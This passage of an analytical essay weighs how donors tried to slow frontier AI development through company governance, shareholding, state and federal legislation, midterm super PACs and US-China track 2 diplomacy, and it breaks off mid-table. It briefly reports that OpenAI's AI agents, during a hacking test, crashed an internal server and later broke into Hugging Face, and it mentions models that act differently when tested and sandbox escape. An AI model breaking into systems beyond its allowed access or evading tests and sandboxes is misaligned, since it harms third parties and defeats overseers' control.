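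The OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can order precautions or halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these terms as conditions for allowing the restructuring. No donor could have bought them, and public officials secured them by threatening to object to the restructuring.

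Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 update* (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, welcomes this but notes that the public doesn't know when or why the delays happened. Even so, this is the most direct evidence in this section of an overseer slowing a developer's releases.

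The same report casts doubt on whether the committee can supervise what happens before a release. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test of their hacking abilities, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face a few days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier problems. It found no sign that the committee's part-time directors had staff to help them oversee the company.

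Every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The agreement gave OpenAI a year, until October 2026, to have a second director who served only the Foundation. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September, would meet that requirement as long as he did not join the company's board.

OpenAI also agreed to keep following its Charter, which includes an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to explain how it would do this, and whether the Foundation's powers would survive a stock-market listing, which OpenAI is reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner.

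### Anthropic's Trust and its pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a safeguard. Its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, and it holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could replace most of the directors who have that power.

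The Trust has appointed directors, including Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. It is less clear whether the Trust restrains Anthropic. An employee has defended it by pointing out that the company consults it on changes to safety policy and sends it reports on new models before their release. Critics reply that part-time trustees depend on the managers for much of their information, so their influence may be much smaller than their legal power.

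Anthropic dropped one of its most important promises while the Trust was in place. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it should have before it trains or releases more capable models, and promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Within a year, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies, which is probably the best evidence that a careful developer can set standards for others.

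Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise, and Anthropic no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it publishes plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

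One would expect a company in a prisoner's dilemma to say that, but a lone pause may still help, since it lowers the risk in Gan's model. However, Gan assumes that all the labs are equally dangerous. If Anthropic is right that it is safer than its rivals, its pause would help less than the model suggests. The new policy still leaves donors with a problem, because they would most want a promise of restraint to hold when competition is close.

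The Trust was probably the wrong tool for preventing this. It protects directors from shareholders who care only about profit, but Anthropic was responding to pressure from other developers. Trustees who agreed that pausing alone would do no good had no reason to replace anyone.

### Did the donors speed up the race?

Critics say that donors who feared an AI race paid for new competitors to join it. Tallinn had the same worry when he invested in Anthropic. "On the one hand, it's great to have this safety-focused thing," he told Semafor. "On the other hand, this is proliferation." In Gan's model, labs race much harder when there are three than when there are two. If donors caused a third serious competitor to exist, the harm could easily outweigh any good they did on its board.

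The donors reply that both companies would have gone ahead without them. OpenAI was already more than a year old when it received the 2017 grant. Its funders think that without the grant it would have looked for investors sooner, and perhaps created its for-profit arm sooner. They hope their involvement slowed OpenAI down. Critics answer that this kind of research is unpredictable, so an extra $30 million bought more chances of a breakthrough. They also doubt OpenAI would have given up a board seat for money it could easily have found elsewhere.

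Tallinn argues that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the start if he and Moskovitz had not. He accepts that having investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped with early hiring. He also defends his investing more broadly, arguing that the more his investments earn, the more he can give to AI safety, and that this money is needed most if AI advances quickly. By November 2025, Moskovitz's stake was worth an estimated $500 million, Forbes India reported, several times the total raised in the 2021 round.

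Tallinn is probably right that the money was replaceable. Google had invested $300 million in Anthropic by early 2023, and the founders already had strong reputations. But later investment does not prove that a company with about a dozen staff and no product could have raised $124 million elsewhere as quickly, or from equally patient investors.

The reply also weakens the original case for investing. If Anthropic could easily have replaced its investors, it had little reason to obey them. Tallinn's idea of displacing careless investors avoids this problem in principle, because who gets the votes and board seats matters even if the company raises the same total. But it works only if the careful investor keeps those votes and seats. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 and Muehlhauser left Anthropic's in 2024, before either company faced its hardest choices about speed.

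### Shareholders after the listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised more than $107 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The round that Tallinn led in 2021 raised about a thousandth as much. Anyone can now buy Anthropic's shares, but they give outsiders very little control.

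| Class of share | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | A company that the seven founders control | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| N | Mainly business partners | None on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |

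The founders decide how to use the Class F share by majority vote, with one vote each. Without a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The arrangement begins to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Some other events, such as the dissolution of the founders' company, can also end it. While it lasts, outside shareholders who want Anthropic to slow down can win a vote only if enough founders agree with them.

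Giving shares to charity doesn't necessarily create an independent voter either. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Dario Amodei holds permanent rights to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend gifts to charity. Those shares were worth about $384 million at the offer price of $83.

The founders' control could also help a cautious company, because impatient shareholders could not vote them out for holding back a model. Anthropic warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation,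 but has pared gains since* (2026). That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, so the company needs to grow very quickly whoever controls the votes.

Small shareholders have one legal tool, a Delaware law that lets holders of $2 million worth of shares in a listed public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public interest. A donor could afford such a lawsuit but would struggle to win it, because the law also gives directors wide discretion over how to strike that balance.

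A donor who cannot outvote the founders might instead refuse to own the shares and urge others to do the same. Selling existing shares takes no money from Anthropic, because a buyer replaces the seller. Divestment can work only if it lowers the share price enough that the company must later sell a larger stake for each dollar it raises, which economists call a higher cost of capital.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen find that refusing to hold a company's shares usually has a tiny effect on the return other investors require. Suppose a company makes up 2% of the stock market, and investors with a tenth of all the money refuse to hold it. If the other investors buy those shares in proportion to their wealth, the company rises from 2% to about 2.2% of their portfolios. They will want only a slightly higher return for holding the extra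 shares, and the increase will be even smaller if the shares tend to move with the rest of the market.

Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that ethical divestment in the United States has changed the cost of capital by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They also found no detectable effect on share prices when a company's ethical status changed. They calculate that raising the cost of capital by one percentage point would require a boycott by investors holding more than 80% of all investable wealth. They advise concerned investors to buy shares and vote instead, but this is poor advice for Anthropic, where the founders have 50.1% of the votes.

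Other economists think that divestment can move prices further. *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, by Cheng, Jondeau, Mojon and Vayanos, accounts for index funds, which hold every company in proportion to its size and do not buy more when others sell. If such funds held half of all the money in the example above, the remaining 40% would have to absorb everything the boycotters sold, and the company's share of their portfolios would rise to 2.5%. This increase is more than twice the one in the original example, but still small. Anthropic could join the Nasdaq-100 index after 15 trading days, so index funds may soon own a good deal of it.

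A higher cost of capital might also make a company behave worse. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that heavily polluting firms pollute more when their cost of capital rises, while cleaner firms hardly change. Nobody has shown that AI developers respond in the same way, but a developer short of money might cut safety research before spending on chips. And if safety-minded investors avoided only Anthropic, some of their money could go to its rivals.

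## Paying for laws and for the election of lawmakers

A donor with shares or a board seat can influence one developer at most, while a law can set a common rule for every developer in a country. In Gan's model, a rule that allows only a year's delay reduces the risk of catastrophe more than a single lab does by almost stopping its capability research.

Advocacy also looks cheap compared with the harm a law could prevent. If a law would make a $1 trillion disaster one percentage point less likely, it is worth $10 billion on average, so a $60 million campaign would pay for itself by raising the law's chance of passing by just 0.6 percentage points. But this calculation would justify almost any campaign against a big enough danger. It also ignores opponents, who can spend money too, and assumes that the law takes effect as the donors wanted. The California and New York legislatures both passed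 strong bills, but California's governor vetoed one and New York's governor had the other weakened.

### From a grant to a state law

In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to draft it and gather support. The advocacy group Encode sponsored two AI safety bills by Scott Wiener, then a state senator. Encode's donors, who helped pay for this work, included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Jaan Tallinn gives, and the Future of Life Institute. The institute had received a very large gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

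Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similar harm, and required them to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which drops the ban. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new frontier model, tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

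New York's RAISE Act developed in much the same way. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that also sponsored SB 53, worked closely with the two legislators behind the act, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments, which removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

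In both states, the disclosure rules became law, but the part that could have stopped a release did not. The advocates can claim some credit for those rules, but it is hard to say how much. Wiener would probably have tried again without any particular sponsor, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it.

The fines are too small to persuade a developer to slow down. In the first worked example, a penalty had to exceed about a fifth of the prize. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, about a hundred-thousandth of what Anthropic raised around its stock-market debut. A developer is fined only for breaking the disclosure rules or its own published plan, so one that follows both can move fast without being fined.

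SB 53 makes a developer follow the plan it publishes, which gives some legal force to promises that used to be voluntary. But the developer may change the plan if it publishes the new version with its reasons. A promise to pause, like the one Anthropic dropped in February 2026, would bind a company under this law only until the company published a new plan without it.

Older laws may slow developers more than new ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that eight states are suing OpenAI and want the court to forbid further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards. Such an order would slow OpenAI more than any disclosure rule, though rivals could take advantage of the delay.

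State laws are also less secure than they look. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to block it. The state replaced the law before any court had ruled, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center says the new version lacks "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both this and President Trump's attempts to override state AI laws by executive order. Congress has so far refused to grant such an override, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

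### Making developers pay for harm

Legislators who can't agree on a limit on the pace of AI development could instead make developers pay for the damage they cause. In the first worked example, rushing stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe would cost the developer an extra 205, about a tenth of what the public would lose. If courts would hold the developer responsible only half the time, it would have to pay 410 when they did.

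But the developer in that example has nothing left after a catastrophe. A company can lose only what it owns, so the threat of damages it could never pay doesn't deter it. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed that when a smaller accident shows a company was risking a much larger one, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Suppose rushing also adds 40 percentage points to the chance of a smaller accident, one the company would survive. Damages of just over 51 per accident would then cancel the gain of 20.5 from rushing, and a company still in business is much more likely to be able to pay them.

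Two bills before Congress deal with accidents of this kind. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would allow lawsuits against the developers and operators of AI agents that hack into computer systems. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists both in its survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Hugging Face, for example, might want to use such a law.

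Liability doesn't require anyone in government to know in advance which precautions are worth taking. But lawsuits take years, and a chief executive who expects to win the race within two years may not care much about a verdict in five. A plaintiff also has to show that the developer's AI caused the harm.

Philanthropists have put some money into this approach. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group whose model law included liability reform. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has also called for AI liability rules.

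### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy lobbied Congress for about two years and closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It wanted government licensing of the most capable AI systems, independent audits, and emergency powers for the government. Few other groups in Washington were asking for rules that strong.

Its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional offices, briefed over 150 congressional aides and, by their own account, persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills. They concede they don't know how much difference this made. This kind of lobbying builds relationships that may produce results years later, so funders who want results within a year will tend to prefer research reports.

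The Survival and Flourishing Fund backed the Center more than once, but the other large funders of AI safety did not fund it. They had some reason for caution, since the Center had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lost two members of its founding team early on. Some funders also thought that clumsy lobbying could turn AI safety into a partisan issue or lead to a bad law that Congress would never repeal. The Center's defenders replied that AI would become a political issue anyway, so avoiding lobbying offered little protection.

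The law made fundraising harder still. Many foundations and charitable accounts can't give to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group, and Founders Pledge doesn't fund such groups. A former employee of the Center guessed that about 2.5% of spending on AI safety, or $20 million of $800 million a year, went to direct advocacy. The guess is very rough, and the plausible range is 1% to 15%. Even so, people who believed that only Congress could restrain the developers spent very little on persuading it.

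A year later, a single advocacy group had raised four times that $20 million, and much of the new money went into elections.

### The 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. Its donors want light national regulation that would override state laws. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of building a very large fund, punishing a few candidates who favoured regulation and helping friendly ones in both parties. A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to support candidates who want stricter rules.

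| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm; Greg and Anna Brockman |
| Midterm spending | Over $63 million, by its own count | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress it backed | 17 | 48 |
| How many won | 10 | 41 |
| The Alex Bores primary | About $15 million for him | About $8 million against him |

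The spending totals and results come from NDTV Profit, which published them two days after the election, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted only $79 million from all AI super PACs, compared with the $117 million these two networks report. Public First may be including spending that the tracker leaves out.

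Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, had raised $80 million when Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* appeared. Half of that came from the AI developer Anthropic and the rest from private donors. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported that the group had received millions from people whose names it doesn't have to disclose.

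*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave $1 million and that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using the company's money on elections. The restriction probably matters less than it seems, since the non-profit can spend Anthropic's gift on lobbying and keep more of the other donors' money for candidates. The network says it spent over $63 million on the midterms, which is more than the $40 million from donors other than Anthropic. Later gifts, or gifts made directly to the super PACs, could explain the difference.

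More than two-fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries went into one race, the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The race cost about $23 million and decided, at most, which of two supporters of AI safety would go to Congress.

The two networks may have cared more about the lesson other politicians would take from the race. If writing an AI law ends a politician's career, few others will write one. Bores lost despite Public First's support, but that support showed that a candidate in his position would get help. Leading the Future got the result it wanted, but Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed out of giving it a second $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the network's role in the race.

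Guardrails Alliance, a much smaller group, started in June with $5 million as a super PAC for technology workers and unions (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). In October it began attacking candidates of both parties in competitive districts (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). It spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana, and *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* (UA.News) reports that both lost. The group also spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, who also lost.

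### Why the win rates prove little

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but neither figure measures the money's effect. If each of Leading the Future's 48 candidates had an 85% chance of winning without its help, about 41 would have won anyway. Many did start with odds that good. The network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to contested general elections by late October.

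White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy. A small gift to a candidate who is sure to win can earn some goodwill and improve the group's record. Crypto and AI super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive races that White could score the morning after the election. That count covers far more crypto money than AI money, so it is weak evidence about either AI network on its own.

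A national swing to the Democrats also makes the results hard to interpret. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham, a Republican who lost in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Republicans backed by Public First did badly too. The group spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election in a district his party had redrawn in its own favour.

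The same swing helped the Democrats Public First backed. Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law, unseated a Republican after the network spent $600,000 against his opponent. Democrats were winning similar seats across the country, so the money may not have decided the race. Scott Wiener also won a House seat with the network's help, but he was already one of the best-known politicians in San Francisco.

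Experiments give better evidence because they can compare voters a campaign reached with similar voters it did not. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, had no average effect on whom people chose in general elections, where most voters already know which party they prefer. Kalla and Broockman did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can rely less on party labels.

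That supports the networks' decision to spend most of their money on primaries. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, whose seat matters more than most for this purpose because she co-chairs a Democratic commission on AI. She won her primary narrowly, which makes it more likely that the money was decisive but doesn't prove it. In a Montana primary, Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on his opponent, but advertising is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

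Money may also buy access to politicians. In another experiment by Kalla and Broockman, an advocacy group asked congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew the attendees were political donors. The effect may be weaker for a super PAC, which doesn't give to candidates directly, but a politician who has benefited from $1 million of advertising will probably agree to talk to the group behind it.

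Access to politicians doesn't guarantee their votes. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then endorsed state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, another of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Public First also can't be sure that the politicians it helped will support a law strict enough to slow any AI developer down.

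The industry's retreat may matter more than the result in any one seat. Leading the Future lost Brockman's second gift and its only named Democratic funder, Ron Conway. Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. Donors who want stricter rules can claim a little credit for this, since they made the industry's spending visible and expensive. But the public had also turned against AI, partly over data centres and jobs, and politicians were likely to notice that however much the super PACs spent.

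### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The bill set the company against many of the advocates who had been its allies. It would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to regular reviews by outside evaluators. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

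The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model, but could not halt it alone. It would have to show an imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. In return, the bill would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

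Nathan Calvin of Encode thought passing the bill would leave the public less protected than it is under existing law. States would lose some of their power to stop a dangerous model. The federal government would get a power it could hardly ever use, because the department would have to prove that no milder measure would work, and the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Calvin and other critics at length. It also objects to the timing, because Anthropic was offering a compromise to a Republican Congress weeks before an election that was likely to produce a stricter Congress.

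Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had offered. He still found it weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that would let the Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt. He also worried that the government would not license the evaluators, who he argued would then compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit.

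Bores pointed to Anthropic's own policy framework from June, in which the company opposed overriding state law unless Congress replaced it with a rigorous federal system. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had lobbied against preemption a year earlier. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that has received money from Good Ventures, said the draft let developers write and loosen their own standards. The group did welcome the access the draft would give evaluators, though, according to *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (Exame, 2026).

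Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the draft was an early text for a few congressional offices and did not contain everything the company wanted. He promised to narrow the preemption clause. He defended a role for the courts because a power to halt models could be abused, but accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the power can't be used. He said the damage threshold came from California's law and was probably due for another look. He also said Anthropic would explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry.

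Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* notes that the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026 and in June made it suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Bullock agreed that someone who took safety seriously might still hesitate to give this president an emergency switch. But a rule that protects Anthropic from such abuse would also shield reckless developers from justified orders.

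The episode should worry donors who fund the same group as Anthropic. Public First Action opposes federal preemption, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), but Anthropic, which supplied half the group's money, was circulating a bill that included preemption. Nobody has shown that Anthropic influenced the group's position. Still, an advocacy group with one dominant corporate donor may find it hard to ask for a law that the donor dislikes, and a law that slows every developer would slow Anthropic too.

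### The new Congress and the veto

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities are large enough to hold hearings and pass bills in the House, but too small to enact a law that President Trump opposes, and he has rejected binding rules on AI.

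Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so every Democrat and four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everybody votes. Even with every Democrat, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

The FRONTIER Act is probably the strongest proposal with real Republican support. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They would have to report incidents, accept independent audits and keep assessing their models for danger. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 53, the act could stop a developer, but only in an emergency, so it would not set the industry's pace in ordinary times.

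Trahan, who wrote the bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, is now rewriting it. Her version would override state laws only where they are weaker, and would require audits and disclosure when developers use AI to build better AI. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. If he leaves, the bill may get stronger but lose the votes it would need to survive a veto.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause all advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The pause would put American developers under the same limit on speed, at least until the agency opened. The act would also be the hardest of these bills to pass. Another obstacle is that some incoming committee chairs are resisting a special House panel on AI because they don't want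 to lose control of the subject.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, sees several ways for Congress to act despite the veto. It can pass measures both parties already like, such as protection for whistleblowers. It can attach others to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. Members of both parties are already trying this with tighter limits on chip sales to China. The Senate can also refuse to confirm officials, and both houses can question company staff under oath about what they are building and which safety tests they have not published.

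Wiblin doubts that these measures would slow the race enough. He thinks Congress will adopt stronger rules only after another shock at least as alarming as the Hugging Face break-in. That is a guess, but if he is right, donors could help by paying for bills to be drafted in advance. A careful bill takes months to write, and legislators who want to act within days of a disaster will use whatever text already exists. The Center for AI Policy's licensing bill was one such text. When the Center closed, its former staff knew of no other advocacy group developing a comparable one.

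## Unofficial diplomacy between the United States and China

Even the strictest of these American laws would not stop developers in China, as their opponents often point out. Trump said when he met Xi Jinping in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Founders Pledge thinks donors can ease the race between the two countries by paying for track 2 diplomacy, or unofficial talks between experts.

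The meetings cost little. Founders Pledge made one grant of $100,000 and another of €115,000, far less than the AI super PACs spent on the 2026 midterms. If talks have even a small chance of calming a race between governments, they could be good value, but that depends on whether anyone with power acts on what is discussed.

### What talks could change

Founders Pledge hopes that talks will make each country less uncertain about the other, and so less inclined to prepare for the worst. Experts can describe the state of AI development in their own country and suggest ways to check what they say, such as monitoring supply chains. They can also report what they learn to their own officials. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than missiles or planes and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.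 Two governments can therefore look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

Suppose the two countries face the payoffs of the stag-hunt example, where being careful is the better choice only if the rival is more than 50% likely to be careful too. Talks would change a government's choice if they raised its estimate of that likelihood from 40% to 60%, but not from 10% to 30%. A country that was secretly racing would also send experts to say it was being careful, so their assurances should not change the estimate much. The experts need evidence that a racing country would find hard to fake, which technical means of checking an agreement could provide.

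Joint work on technical problems requires less trust. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes two topics that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at a Brookings event: how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and how to build sandboxes, the closed computing environments for testing AI, that a model can't escape. A Chinese developer that learned to build a better sandbox would be safer even if the governments agreed on nothing. But such work makes caution easier and does little to make anyone slow down.

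Repeated meetings also train people to understand both AI and the other country's politics, and these people may later advise or join a government. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that runs such talks, says the talks give participants a "road map" of how each side might react.

The best recent evidence for unofficial diplomacy comes from its use in preparing official talks. China cut off direct military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that, according to Sarah Beran, then the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, the American side used track 2 meetings to float ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks. American officials then negotiated the details through formal channels, and in 2023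 Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, credits years of unofficial discussion for the two leaders' 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Both speakers take part in track 2 talks and have reason to think well of them. Beran's account is stronger, because she was in government at the time and describes how officials used the meetings. Shanahan says the nuclear agreement was possible only because of track 2, but leaders of two nuclear powers might have wanted that agreement anyway.

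Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop. The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in 2024 and then no more for two years. Unofficial talks multiplied over the same period, and Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports that Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 between China and the West. Having this many helps keep the two sides in contact, but it also means that a donor who funds another may add little.

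Finally, Founders Pledge hopes that experts who know each other could pass messages in a crisis. Official hotlines can fail. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a line set up for such emergencies, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An American expert might still reach a Chinese colleague, but this would help only if somebody in power trusted the message.

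### From governments to companies

Unofficial talks don't directly change what a developer gains by going faster. But if they persuade Congress and the president that China is being careful, American leaders might accept a common rule that they would otherwise reject for fear of losing to China, and might stop urging American companies to hurry. Dario Amodei, who gave foreign competition as his reason for not slowing down, would then have to slow down to show that he meant it.

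This chain fails at its first step if a government wants to win even when it feels safe. After the November 2026 summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was obviously ahead and "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). If the administration already believes it leads, overestimating China is not why it is racing. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, experts who could establish this would correct an important American mistake, but some officials might treat the news as a chance to extend the lead.

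Chinese officials have their own reasons for distrust. In September 2026, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow frontier development, but the idea was poorly received in China, according to KPBS. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, thinks Beijing may see such proposals as a covert way to contain its rise. Anthropic, for example, supports a slower pace and also wants tighter limits on the chips China can buy. In unofficial talks, participants can explain why an American might sincerely want both, but a Chinese official has good reason to worry more about the chip limits.

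Developers would also keep competing for customers, so even complete trust between Washington and Beijing would slow them very little until at least one government used the opportunity to pass a rule. Track 2 diplomacy is therefore most useful to donors who also have a plan for legislation.

### What the donors paid for

The $100,000 grant went to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, for talks in which American and Chinese experts on national security and technology discuss the dangers of military AI and draw up recommendations. Brookings has held talks on this subject with Tsinghua University in Beijing since 2019, and Brookings' *From Geneva* features a participant with seven years' experience of a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security. If this is the dialogue that Founders Pledge supported, it predates the grant, so the money helped it continue or grow, and only part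 of any results would be due to the grant.

The €115,000 grant paid for talks organised by the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) and INHR, a non-profit that arranges meetings between experts. In May 2024 experts from the United States, China and other countries met in Thailand to discuss how AI could make biological and other weapons of mass destruction more dangerous. The grant thus funded discussion of biosecurity, which the official talks in Geneva that month had left out. Founders Pledge does not claim that either grant changed a government's policy.

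Founders Pledge has also recommended FAR.AI, a research organisation that runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The meetings bring together leading AI scientists, mainly from China and the West, who sign a joint statement at the end. Signatories have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

| Meeting | What the scientists called for |
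|---|---|
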